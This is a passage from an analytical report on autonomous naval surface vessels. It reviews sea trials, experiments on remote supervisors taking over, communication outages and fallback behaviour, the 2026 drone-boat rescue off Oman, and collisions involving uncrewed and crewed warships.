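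Published comparisons between this kind of software and human navigators in the same encounters are hard to find, but a training system for deck officers suggests how to make one. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes a simulator in which students identify the vessel that presents a risk. They report its distance at the closest approach, the time until then and the resulting risk, and recommend an action. In one late-evening scene, they have to work out which way the vessels are facing from their lights, and can also bring up a radar display.

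Researchers could give the same scenes to qualified officers and to collision-avoidance software, then compare their answers and the outcomes. The software would have to work from the same images and radar as the officers, because giving it every ship's exact position and course would remove what may be the hardest part of the task.

### What simulation leaves out

Simulators often supply cleaner position data than real sensors do. When a real radar loses a small boat in sea clutter and then finds it again, the software may treat it as a new vessel with no known course. Testers can add errors to the simulated data, but they have to guess how often such errors occur and whether several happen together. Whether they happen together matters most, because the rough sea that hides a small boat from radar also blurs the camera's view of it.

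People are also hard to simulate. A simulated ship that replays a recorded track will not react to the vessel under test, even when a real crew would have turned away. A ship programmed to react may do so too reliably. Real crews misunderstand each other, break rules for convenience and make agreements by radio. Some might also steer towards an uncrewed vessel to see what it does.

A real vessel can move differently from its simulated model. At 12 knots, a 50-metre vessel travels its own length in about eight seconds, so a short delay in the steering gear noticeably reduces the room available for a late turn. Waves and a heavy fuel load also change how a hull responds. A co-simulation can include some of these effects by connecting separate models of the ship's parts. *Sim2Sea* (2026) transfers a navigation policy from simulation to a vessel in congested waters. Even with such work, a navy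 has to test the finished vessel at sea.

### Sea trials

The table lists the main published trials. Those before 2025 are history, because the software has changed since. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Vessel and year | Distance or time | People aboard | Human control reported | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, 2020 | More than 4,700 miles | Crew | 3% of the distance | Pentagon |
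| Nomad, 2021 | 4,421 miles | Not stated | 2% of the distance | US Navy |
| Suzaku, 2022 | About 430 miles | Crew | A few per cent at most | Project partners |
| Defiant, 2025 | More than 2,100 miles | Nobody | Not stated | DARPA |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | More than 2,000 miles | Not stated | Not stated | Leidos |
| US Navy medium vessel trials, 2026 | More than 360 miles each | Not stated | One command input | US Navy |
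| Former US Navy support ship, 2026 | About 3.5 hours | Not stated | Monitored from shore | HD Hyundai and Anduril |

Ranger and Nomad belonged to Ghost Fleet Overlord, a Pentagon programme that converted commercial vessels for autonomous operation. USNI News' *Pentagon ‘Ghost Fleet’ Ship Makes Record-Breaking Trip from Mobile to California* (2020) describes Ranger's seven-week trip from the Gulf of Mexico to California. Marine Industry News' *Ghost Fleet ship transits Panama Canal* reports the Pentagon's figure that 97% of the trip was in autonomous mode. The U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) gives the corresponding figure for Nomad. On both voyages people steered through the Panama Canal, which is about 43 nautical miles long. By these figures, people also steered for about 100 miles outside the canal on Ranger's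 voyage and 45 on Nomad's. If those miles were in harbours and their approaches, people were in control where the collision rules were hardest to follow.

The percentage of distance covered autonomously is also a poor measure of how often people intervened. If someone had taken control of Nomad for ten minutes at 12 knots to prevent a collision, the autonomous share would have fallen by less than 0.05 percentage points. After reaching California, Ranger took part in a naval exercise and operated autonomously for more than 130 hours over about 950 miles. According to an official account on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command website, it complied with the collision rules during the exercise. Assessing that claim would require knowing how many ships Ranger met and how often it had to give way.

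The Japanese container ship Suzaku is an exception, because its project partners published a measure of traffic. In 2022 it sailed between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, through some of the world's busiest coastal waters, with a crew ready to step in. The company that supplied its lookout system counted 107 avoiding manoeuvres on the outward leg, and between 400 and 500 ships avoided. The supplier had an interest in a good result and did not show that every manoeuvre followed the rules. Even so, a few hundred miles in heavy traffic may be a better test of collision avoidance than several thousand miles across the open Pacific.

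Sea Hunter made its first round trip between San Diego and Hawaii before the Overlord voyages. Leidos announced in 2019 that nobody had been aboard, except when people from an escort vessel briefly boarded to check the machinery. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* reports Sea Hunter's 2026 voyage from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, which repeated half of that trip with newer software.

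Leidos also claims more than 14,000 hours and 200,000 miles of "safe autonomous operation" across its vessels and software. If "safe" means no collisions, a fleet that averaged one collision every 4,700 hours would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that record. That rate is roughly one collision a year for a vessel that spends half the year at sea. The record therefore can't rule out an unacceptable collision rate, and the hours come from more than a decade of changing software.

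Defiant offers the clearest evidence of sailing with nobody on board, because it has no space for a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* describes a five-day voyage of more than 1,100 miles from Washington State to California in September 2025, followed by another 1,000 miles. The vessel also docked and entered and left harbour several times under its own software. DARPA does not say how many ships Defiant met or how often people ashore intervened. Improvements to the vessel's perception and navigation software were still in final acceptance trials in March 2026, so the 2025 voyages tested an earlier version.

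The Navy's 2026 trials of medium uncrewed vessels had a stricter condition. Each vessel had to run about 26 hours and more than 360 miles with a single input from a control station, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B*. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* adds that the Navy assessed how well the vessels perceived their surroundings and navigated under the collision rules. This is better evidence than a manufacturer's demonstration because the Navy, as the customer, set the test and a company could fail it.

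The shipbuilder Birdon apparently did not meet the Navy's requirements. The Vanguard USA, citing USNI News, reports that it fell short, whereas Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) lists it among seven companies that completed the testing. The Vanguard USA's account fits the payments better, because the Navy gave production agreements to three companies and $15 million each to three others, but nothing to Birdon.

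The 26-hour run is still short. A vessel that needed help once every nine hours on average would complete 26 hours without help about one time in eighteen. The Navy published no figures for traffic or closest approaches, and 26 hours in open water might include very few encounters that required a turn. Phase two of the programme drops the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea, but this need not weaken the navigation test.

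Other recent trials add little evidence that outsiders can check. MarineLink's *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* reports that two small vessels built by HII, an American shipbuilder, passed government-led assessments of their autonomy after testing in December 2025, but gives no scores. HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilder, and Anduril, an American defence company, demonstrated their software on a 368-ton support ship off California. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the test included responses to system failures and that shore stations monitored it in real time.

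Navies could make future trials much more informative by publishing data that their vessels can already record. For each encounter, they could report the type of vessel, which vessel had to give way, when the software acted and how close the two came. They could also list every time a person took control, and why. Engineers could then replay each takeover in simulation, without the person, to estimate whether the software would have avoided the other ship.

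## Experiments with remote supervisors and lost links

A remote supervisor who takes over from collision-avoidance software may prevent an accident or may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. Removing the supervisor therefore reduces safety only to the extent that their interventions were improving it. Researchers have started to measure this effect in simulators, where they can make the software fail on purpose and observe how the supervisor responds.

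### A ferry in a Norwegian canal

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). Sixteen licensed navigators and 16 gamers supervised a simulated copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim. After they had watched for 5 or 30 minutes, a small boat approached and the ferry stopped to let it pass, which left the ferry in the path of a second boat. The software could not handle two boats at once, so the participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to press a button and steer clear with a joystick. The table gives the share of takeovers that came before the collision.

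| Time available | Ferries and traffic | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One ferry, fewer than ten boats | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three ferries, fifteen boats | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One ferry, fewer than ten boats | 100% | 100% |
| 60 seconds | Three ferries, fifteen boats | 100% | 100% |

The zero success rate rests on little data. Every share is a multiple of a quarter, so each group may have had as few as four sessions. Four people with an even chance of success would all fail about one time in sixteen. The participants with three ferries also had heavier traffic to watch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more ferries from the effect of more traffic.

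Taking over in time did not always prevent a collision either. In three sessions the participant took control and still collided. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still further from the ferry than the combined length of boat and ferry, about 15 metres. In their statistical model, the chance of an adequate takeover was 69% with a minute available and 20% with 20 seconds.

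Navigators did no better than gamers. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, report the same result from an experiment with the same design. They also found that longer monitoring bored people but only slightly affected their performance. A navy should be careful with both findings. Navigators' training may matter more in an encounter between several ships, which requires knowledge of the collision rules, than in a canal emergency, which requires quick reactions. Half an hour of monitoring is also short compared with a four-hour watch.

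The time a naval supervisor would get depends on what the sensors detect. Two ships in open water may have a quarter of an hour before their closest approach, far more than the experiment allowed. But a vessel travelling at 12 knots would reach a swimmer first detected 200 metres ahead in about 32 seconds. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on automated inland vessels in which takeovers could be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

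Mariners think they would need longer. Christensen and colleagues cite survey results for merchant ships in which regaining awareness took minutes, including the walk to the controls. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) examines whether the time needed depends on experience at sea and factors such as traffic density, weather and fatigue. Survey answers can help in designing simulator exercises, but they record mariners' beliefs about themselves, and someone who has never supervised an uncrewed vessel may badly overestimate or underestimate the time needed.

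### Attention and missing information

Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes how good automation can weaken the skills of the person supervising it. An operator who seldom has to intervene on a long ocean passage loses practice and "ship sense", the feel for how a vessel is behaving. The alarm then sounds during the hardest few minutes of the voyage, and the operator has to work out where the vessel is, what surrounds it and what the software has already tried.

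An officer on the bridge notices when the engine noise changes or the hull starts to slam into the waves. Lynch points out in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that a remote operator lacks those physical cues and depends more on the technology. The problem is well known, but little maritime research addresses it. Saghafian et al. included 223 articles from 2013 to 2023 in a review covering several industries, and only 15 were maritime.

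The supervisor may even get a less detailed image than the software does. With the thermal camera described earlier, a head in the water spans about five pixels at 60 metres. If the vessel shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width to save bandwidth, the head spans little more than one pixel on the supervisor's screen. If the software misses a swimmer and the supervisor cannot see the swimmer in the transmitted picture, the supervisor cannot correct the error. A better design would also send small patches of the original image around anything the software finds doubtful, but this would not help if the software overlooked the swimmer entirely.

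### Measures to help the supervisor

Warnings have the best experimental support. In the canal experiment, they clearly affected whether people took over in time, especially when time was short. But software must detect that it is in difficulty before it can warn anyone, so it will give no warning about a wooden skiff it has not detected.

Explanations might help a supervisor judge a manoeuvre before approving it. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced officers a planned turn alongside the original route and one alternative, with a short reason for the choice, such as a larger passing distance. The officers found this valuable when several ships were involved, though it could also add to their workload. A study of four people can help improve a screen layout, but it is too small to estimate an error rate.

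The method is also biased toward the software's plan. It explains the plan by giving its greatest advantage over the alternative, so a supervisor gets the best argument for the plan and none against it. The simulation supplied perfect positions for all other vessels, so the officers never had to judge a persuasive explanation based on a faulty track.

Christensen and colleagues tried to give the supervisor more time to take over. Their system uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets pictures and text, to choose a cautious short manoeuvre in the meantime. The model can only hold position or pick a path that other software has found to be over clear water, and the operator can override it at once with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, it made better choices than simple rules based on distance alone, and models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly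 as well as slower ones. In live harbour runs, however, the model took about 30 seconds, during which a vessel at 12 knots would travel 185 metres.

One of their tests shows how the two duties can conflict. The researchers counted it as a success when the system moved further from a fire. That is sensible for an empty ferry near a burning quay, but flames on a boat may be a distress signal, and the people on board need the autonomous vessel to come closer or at least stay where it is.

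NTNU has also redesigned the operator's desk. According to the Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, the Prometheus workstation went through seven rounds of design. Christensen and colleagues describe its main features as a large camera view and clear signs of who or what has control. These signs address a dangerous error in which the operator thinks the software is steering, while the software is set to leave steering to the operator.

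### When a supervisor makes things worse

Supervisors can also spoil good manoeuvres. Let q be the share of encounters that the software would get wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and w the share of sound manoeuvres that the supervisor ruins. The supervisor's net benefit per encounter is

qc − (1 − q)w

Suppose the software gets 1% of encounters wrong, and the supervisor corrects 70% of these errors but ruins 0.5% of the sound manoeuvres. In a thousand encounters, the supervisor then prevents about seven errors and causes about five. If the software's error rate fell below about 0.7%, the same supervisor would cause more errors than they prevented.

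The 70% is close to the canal result with a minute available, but the 0.5% is only an assumption and should not guide naval policy. The formula shows the need to measure how often people interfere when the software does not need help, which an experiment where it always needs help cannot do. The formula also treats all errors as equal, although a supervisor might prevent a few fatal collisions while causing several harmless detours.

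A remote supervisor who is poor at avoiding collisions may still help a vessel meet its duty to assist. The supervisor usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide whether the people in a drifting skiff need help, and the decision depends on talking to them. The canal experiment did not test this kind of decision.

### One person and several vessels

Navies want each operator to cover more vessels because their fleets are growing quickly. The US Navy went from four small uncrewed vessels to hundreds during 2025, Fletcher reported in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). It expects to have thousands by 2030, according to Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026). To watch 1,000 boats around the clock in eight-hour shifts, it would need 3,000 operators a day if each watched one boat, or 1,000 if each watched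 three.

Commercial companies are also moving from one operator per vessel to operators who oversee several, according to *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* (Gilissen, 2026). But in December 2025 Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions.

The trials announced since the canal experiment do not clearly fill that gap. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that a Norwegian centre supervised three cargo vessels at once for the first time. That count is for the whole centre, so the number of vessels per supervisor depends on how many people were on duty. The Department of War's *USV Swarm Demonstrates Maritime Security Capabilities During Exercise Salaknib 26* reports that American soldiers in the Philippines used a "swarm" of autonomous boats in 2026 to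 screen a supply ship as it approached port, but it does not give the number of boats or operators.

The US Navy fired live weapons from a small uncrewed boat off Hawaii in July 2026. EIN Presswire's *USVDIV-32 conducts a live-fire exercise at RIMPAC 2026* (2026) describes several operators ashore for that single boat, with one sailor at the helm. That is reasonable for firing weapons, but it suggests that one supervisor for several boats may be enough only for quiet patrols, and not when judgement matters most. Two boats under the same supervisor can also need help at the same time. If each of ten boats independently needed attention 5% of the time, two or more would need it together about 9% of the time. Bad weather or jamming would raise that share by affecting many boats at once.

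### Delay, bandwidth and outages

A signal relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres up, takes about a quarter of a second to go up and down. The operator therefore sees the scene a quarter of a second late, and the command takes just as long to return, for a total delay of about half a second. At 12 knots the vessel moves 3 metres in that time, which matters a great deal beside a swimmer, though hardly at all in open water. Satellites in low orbit cut the delay to a small fraction of that half second.

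Bandwidth limits how many vessels can send useful pictures. A high-definition video stream needs roughly 4 megabits per second, so two dozen boats with two streams each would need about 190 megabits per second. Short reports of position and condition would need about one five-thousandth as much as the video. If the link is crowded, the operator may see only dots on a chart, which show where each boat is but not whether someone is waving at it.

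The US Navy has had trouble with Starlink, SpaceX's low-orbit satellite network. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, says the network struggled in April 2025 during California tests involving several boats and flying drones. The Navy's safety report also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. In August 2025, a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed vessels "bobbing off the California coast" and halted operations for almost an hour.

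An outage like this removes oversight from the whole group at once, and supervisors can regain it only gradually. If one person needed two minutes to understand each boat's situation after the link returned, covering 24 boats would take 48 minutes. Eight people with three boats each would need six minutes. A second network would help only if it shared no satellites, ground stations or software with the first.

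Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the benefits of Starlink, a cheap service available almost everywhere, outweigh the risk of outages. This is a fair argument for a navy choosing between Starlink and a slower or scarcer link, but the boats still need the same capabilities during an outage.

### Jamming and radio silence

In a conflict, enemies may jam the link, and a navy may also switch it off. Jamming drowns a signal in noise at the receiver, so it can break the link in one direction while the other still works. If a jammer near the vessel blocks incoming commands, the vessel's pictures may still reach the operator, who could then see a mistake but not stop it.

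A vessel under radio silence can receive orders but sends nothing back. Ships stop transmitting because an enemy can locate them by their signals, and a vessel that streams video all day is easy to find. A commander could still order a silent vessel to turn or stop, but would have no current picture on which to base the order, so human oversight would be only partial.

These interruptions are most likely in situations where mistakes could do the most harm. Near a hostile coast, other ships may have turned off their lights and AIS, and nervous patrol crews may fire at a vessel that does not answer. After a battle, there may be survivors in the water while both sides are still jamming. Interference may also block satellite navigation. If the vessel then estimates its position from its speed and heading, an unexpected one-knot current would make that estimate wrong by a nautical mile after an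 hour, and the vessel could enter a closed area without its software detecting it.

### Four fallback states

Even a remotely steered vessel needs some autonomy in case it loses its link to the operator. Remotely driven road vehicles have the same problem. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes a standard that requires them to have enough self-driving ability to reach a safe condition when the link degrades or fails. But *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) warns that a car that responds by braking in its lane may be hit from behind.

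An uncrewed vessel has four basic choices. Each can help with one duty and interfere with the other.

| Fallback state | Crossing a territorial sea | Beside people in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and drift | May block a traffic lane or drift into a closed area | Stops the propellers, but wind may push the hull onto people or away from them |
| Hold position | Predictable for other ships, but interrupts continuous passage | Keeps help nearby only if the vessel moves with the people |
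| Continue as planned | Keeps the passage continuous, but the plan may be out of date | Abandons them |
| Return or leave | Ends the passage, but may mean turning across traffic | Abandons them, unless leaving is the only way to raise the alarm |

A vessel that has stopped with working engines must still follow the collision rules, which include keeping a lookout and giving way when required, so its collision-avoidance software has to stay on. If a ship is following 2 miles behind at 15 knots, its crew has eight minutes to notice that the vessel ahead has stopped.

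During a rescue, people's survival can depend on whether the vessel stops or holds position. A stopped vessel that starts 100 metres upwind of swimmers and drifts downwind half a knot faster than they do would reach them in about six and a half minutes. If the vessel instead used its engines to stay over a fixed point on the seabed, a one-knot current would carry the swimmers 200 metres away in the same time. At that distance, the thermal camera has only an even chance of detecting a head. The vessel has to hold its position relative to the people, so its software must keep finding them.

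The vessel could be right to leave the scene to call for help if nobody else knows about the emergency. Losing a satellite link does not disable the marine radio, so the vessel should first send a distress relay on VHF and release any rafts. If jamming blocks the radio too and extends 5 miles, the vessel would need 25 minutes at 12 knots to get clear and another 25 to come back. The trip might save people whom no other ship would come to help. There is much less reason to go once a rescue centre has acknowledged the alert, so the vessel needs a record of whether anyone has answered.

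A vessel's fallback after losing its link should depend on its situation. It should stay with people in distress, otherwise follow an approved route out of a territorial sea, and hold position only in open water clear of traffic. Return routes need similar care, because two dozen boats that lose the same link and all head for the same point risk colliding.

The designers also have to choose how long the vessel should wait before treating a lost link as a failure. If it changed its behaviour after every two-second interruption, other crews would see it stop and start for no visible reason. If it waited ten minutes at 12 knots, it would travel 2 nautical miles on its last instructions. The wait could depend on the surroundings, from a few seconds beside a swimmer to several minutes in empty water.

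Navies could test these choices by cutting the link without warning during an exercise, once in a marked traffic lane and once beside drifting dummies. They would need safety boats nearby with an independent way to stop the vessel. The useful measurements would be how far the vessel strayed from its lane, how long it kept the dummies in view and how soon an operator understood the situation after the link returned.

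## The operating record: rescues, deployments and accidents

In June 2026 an uncrewed naval vessel rescued two people from the sea off Oman, apparently while a remote operator was steering it. The rescue is therefore better evidence that a small vessel can help survivors than that software can carry out a rescue alone.

### The rescue off Oman

Early on 9 June in Oman (the evening of 8 June in Washington), a US Army Apache helicopter went down in the sea near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said Iran had shot it down. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, gave no cause. CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026) lists the Navy's Task Force 59 among the units that helped but does not mention a drone boat. Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, confirmed the same day that the drone boat involved in the rescue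 was one of the task force's Corsairs. He said commanders chose it because it was close and capable, according to MarineLink.

ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) gives the fullest sequence of events, based on a US official's account. The boat located the two soldiers, who boarded it. It carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up. They had been in the sea for about two hours and were in stable condition.

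The timing is less clear. CENTCOM's statement puts the rescue at 7.33 p.m. Washington time (3.33 a.m. in Oman), but ABC News took that as the time of the crash. *US soldiers rescued by drone after Apache helicopter goes down* (Sampson, 2026) gives it as the time of the rescue, which fits The Maritime Executive's (2026) report that the helicopter crashed at about 1.30 a.m. local time. The sun rises in northern Oman at about 5.20 a.m. in early June. If the helicopter crashed at 1.30, the boat reached the soldiers in darkness and needed its thermal camera or a light on the survivors. If it crashed at 3.33, the boat arrived around sunrise and could use its ordinary cameras.

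### Who found the soldiers and who steered

Gambrell and Price (2026) reported in *Trump says U.S. 'must' respond after Iran shots down Army helicopter* that Hawkins said the boat located the soldiers. But Swanson wrote in *Unmanned Ship to the Rescue* that the boat went to the survivors' known location. Both could be true if someone supplied an approximate position and the boat's sensors then detected the two men.

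The boat also seems to have had a good position to search. People who drift at one knot in an unknown direction for two hours could be anywhere within an area of about 12.6 square nautical miles. A boat searching that area at 10 knots for half an hour, with a sweep width of 0.2 nautical miles, would have about an 8% chance of finding them. A survival radio, a beacon or a light could have raised that chance greatly.

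Military officials told American media that an operator remotely piloted the Corsair, the drone boat that rescued a downed Apache crew, according to an AFP report in Space War, *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push*. This is the most direct evidence about who steered, though the software may still have steered part of the way. DefenseScoop (2026) calls the Corsair an autonomous vessel, which describes its capabilities and does not contradict AFP. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* adds that human operators normally stay in the loop by datalink.

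It is also unclear whether the operator was a sailor. According to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026), Task Force 59 has mostly used drones that contractors own and operate. If a civilian contractor steered this Corsair, the case for classing it as a warship would be weaker, but the duty to assist would not change.

The table sets the rescue against the five steps of helping people in distress.

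| Step | What happened off Oman | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The boat located two people in the water | The boat's sensors, with either the software or the operator recognising them |
| Assess | Commanders knew that a helicopter was down and its crew in danger | People |
| Decide | Commanders sent the boat | People |
| Act | The boat approached, the soldiers boarded, and a helicopter later lifted them off | The boat, under remote steering according to AFP; the soldiers; the helicopter crew |
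| Report | Someone arranged the meeting with the helicopter | Probably people |

The Corsair performed much of the fourth step, which many lawyers and engineers expected to be the hardest for a vessel without a crew. It reached two people without injuring them, stayed close enough for them to board and carried them to a helicopter. Humans performed the second and third steps, which would be the hardest to leave to software.

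### If the emergency had been different

Much of the rescue depended on the soldiers. Swanson notes that publicity photographs of the Corsair show no obvious steps or handholds on its steep sides, and that an inflated life jacket makes climbing harder. Saronic did not answer when Swanson asked how the men were supposed to board. Mario Vittone, a retired Coast Guard rescue swimmer, told Swanson that the men had undoubtedly been trained to board a Corsair. A former commander of the task force said the unit had practised such rescues "in benign situations".

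An unconscious survivor could not have climbed aboard, and the Corsair had nobody to pull one up. A second survivor might have kept the first one's face above water, but would have struggled to lift a limp adult in wet clothing over the side. A lifting device would solve only part of the problem, because a robot has limited value to severely injured people if no medic is present (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Colder water could also have kept survivors from climbing aboard. The sea off Oman is about 30°C in June, but two hours in water at 5°C could leave a fit soldier too weak to grip a rail.

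In rough seas the boat might have survived but been unable to help anyone. Saronic wrote in a blog post, quoted by Space War, that some conditions in a January test would have been too much for a person on board. This is good evidence that the hull is tough, but survivors have to endure the same motion, and on a Corsair they have to ride on the outside. A side that rises and falls by a metre with each wave can also strike a swimmer trying to board.

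A crowd would have exceeded the boat's capacity. At about five adults per trip, thirty people would need six trips. If the helicopter waited 5 nautical miles away and the boat travelled at 15 knots, each leg would take 20 minutes, and moving everyone would take about three hours and forty minutes, excluding boarding time. People might also not wait their turn, and if ten frightened swimmers grabbed the same side of a 7-metre boat, they could tip it over. An operator would have to decide whether to back away from them.

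The Oman rescue did not test whether the software could start a rescue without a supervisor. If nobody had known about the crash, a Corsair passing on patrol would have had to detect two heads without help, work out that they belonged to people in danger and interrupt its mission.

### Other rescues, and failures that leave no trace

Hawkins described the Oman operation as the US military's first known drone rescue at sea. The Maritime Executive called it the first known rescue at sea by any unmanned vessel, which is true only if small rescue devices do not count as vessels. In 2016 rescuers on the Greek island of Lesbos used EMILY, a remote-controlled motorised buoy about 1.2 metres long, to reach refugees in the water. The US Office of Naval Research has credited EMILY with helping to save nearly 300 people. In January 2018 an Australian lifeguard used an aerial drone to drop a flotation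 device to two teenagers caught in heavy surf at Lennox Head, and they held on to it as they made their way ashore.

In both cases, people controlled the device and already knew that someone needed help. The cases still support carrying flotation equipment on uncrewed naval vessels, since something to hold may keep a conscious person alive until a crew arrives.

Failures to help are much harder to count. If an uncrewed vessel passes a swimmer without detecting them and the swimmer drowns, its operators may never learn of it, because the vessel's log would show an uneventful patrol. Crewed ships can also miss people, but when a crew sees people and leaves them, there are witnesses. In 1988 the US Navy ship Dubuque met a drifting boat full of Vietnamese refugees, gave them food and water and sailed on. Dozens died. Survivors and sailors could describe the encounter, and a court martial convicted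 the captain of dereliction of duty.

A navy could compare its uncrewed vessels' tracks with later reports of missing people to look for some of the cases where a vessel failed to detect people in distress. If a vessel passed within half a mile of a place where a boat sank, analysts could review its stored video by hand. This would work only if the vessel kept the video, and a vessel at sea for a month might have room to store only the frames its software flagged.

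### Seahawk with the carrier group

Seahawk's current deployment could produce better evidence about navigation than the Corsair rescue, because the vessel is larger and the voyage is long. Seahawk moved from the Navy's experimental programme to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. It then joined the strike group of the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt.

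The Maritime Executive reports that the carrier left San Diego on 8 October, while The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* gives late September. Leidos announced on 8 September that Seahawk was already deployed with the group. Both departure dates are later than that, so the announcement probably referred to training before the voyage.

Neither The Maritime Executive nor The Straits Times states whether anyone was aboard Seahawk as it left port, or who was steering. OKDIARIO cites a Navy photo caption from an earlier departure from San Diego, in August 2025, which names a squadron of uncrewed vessels and a Navy research centre as the operators. However, operating an autonomous vessel can mean steering it, watching it or only giving it a destination. A sailor used a local remote control in April, and people may well have controlled the latest departure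 too, since a harbour leaves little room to correct a mistake.

The group's other ships also make the deployment easier. Their radars and helicopters can detect traffic well beyond Seahawk's horizon, and their officers can ask a fishing boat by radio to keep clear before Seahawk has to respond. Completing the voyage without a collision would be good evidence that Seahawk can sail in company under supervision. A long stretch out of sight of the other ships, particularly in busy water, would reveal more about its own software.

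In September the Navy released pictures of the destroyer Chafee and Seahawk practising astern refuelling, in which one vessel follows another with a hose between them and has to match its speed until the fuel has transferred. The exercise tests fine control of the engines and rudder, but it involves two cooperating vessels and little interpretation of the collision rules. Seahawk's strike group is also due to join Keen Sword 2027, an exercise with Japan, according to SlashGear's *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship*. Seahawk could meet many more large ships there.

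Seahawk's passage to the Middle East could test its coastal navigation. The usual route from the Pacific runs through the straits near Singapore or Indonesia, where ships follow traffic lanes in narrow, crowded water and coast stations call them by radio. If Seahawk goes that way, the Navy could learn whether its software keeps to the lane and whether someone on another ship answers the radio calls to it. ExecutiveBiz reported Leidos's claim that Seahawk has followed waypoints without GPS and stayed on course when the signal returned. The claim would be more informative if it included the distance covered and the current, since a vessel can hold a straight line without GPS far more easily for ten minutes than for ten hours.

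Reports conflict on whether Seahawk took part in an earlier deployment, the 2026 RIMPAC exercise near Hawaii. The Straits Times, citing Leidos, reports that the carrier's personnel operated Seahawk during the exercise. ExecutiveBiz, also relying on Leidos, says Seahawk's sister vessel, Sea Hunter, was the only medium uncrewed vessel there. At least one report is wrong, and any tally of Seahawk's experience depends on which.

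Corsairs have also travelled long distances, though the figures come mostly from the manufacturer. TWZ gives Saronic's total as more than 100,000 nautical miles. In one test, eight boats covered more than 4,500 miles, or about 560 each, more than 70 miles offshore, according to gCaptain. One boat loitered for five days and ran its engine only when it needed to return to its station, Marine Industry News reported. These results are strong evidence of endurance but weaker evidence that the boats can avoid other ships, because there may be little traffic that far out.

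### Two accidents off California

Two accidents during US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 show how drone boats can endanger each other and the people working with them. Reuters reported both that August, citing videos and people familiar with the tests.

In the first incident, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by the American company BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Others rescued the captain, who declined medical attention. In the second incident, an uncrewed boat stalled during a demonstration. While officials tried to fix the software, another uncrewed boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. BlackSea made one of the boats and Saronic, which also makes the Corsair, made the other.

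A source told Reuters that the problems came from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unnamed person, not a published inquiry. It also doesn't establish whether the second boat failed to detect the stalled one, detected it but chose the wrong response, or chose the right response but the command never reached the engine, and each fault would need a different repair.

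The second accident is worrying because a stationary boat is one of the easier obstacles for collision-avoidance software, which does not have to predict the boat's course or decide which vessel gives way. But boats that operate as a group may be allowed to come much closer to each other than to other vessels. If the lead boat stops, a boat following 50 metres behind at 20 knots has about five seconds to avoid it. The officials present could hardly have reacted in time, so human oversight of such a group depends on safe spacing as well as attentive people.

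Both boats were also built during a period of rapid development, and Saronic and BlackSea have had more than a year to correct the faults. The accidents are therefore better evidence of what kinds of failure to test for than of how often today's boats fail.

### Three accidents with crews on board

Crewed warships have had far worse accidents, and official inquiries have explained them in much more detail. In June 2017 the American destroyer Fitzgerald collided at night with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, and seven sailors died. The ships were crossing, and Fitzgerald had to give way because the other ship was on its starboard side. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, blamed the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action. The Navy's report found that the destroyer's lookouts were watching only the port side.

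Two months later another destroyer, John S. McCain, collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died. A sailor moving control of the engines to a second station on the bridge had accidentally moved the steering too, so the helmsman thought the steering had failed. Within about three minutes the ship had turned into the tanker's path. The NTSB found that weak Navy oversight had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures for the bridge controls.

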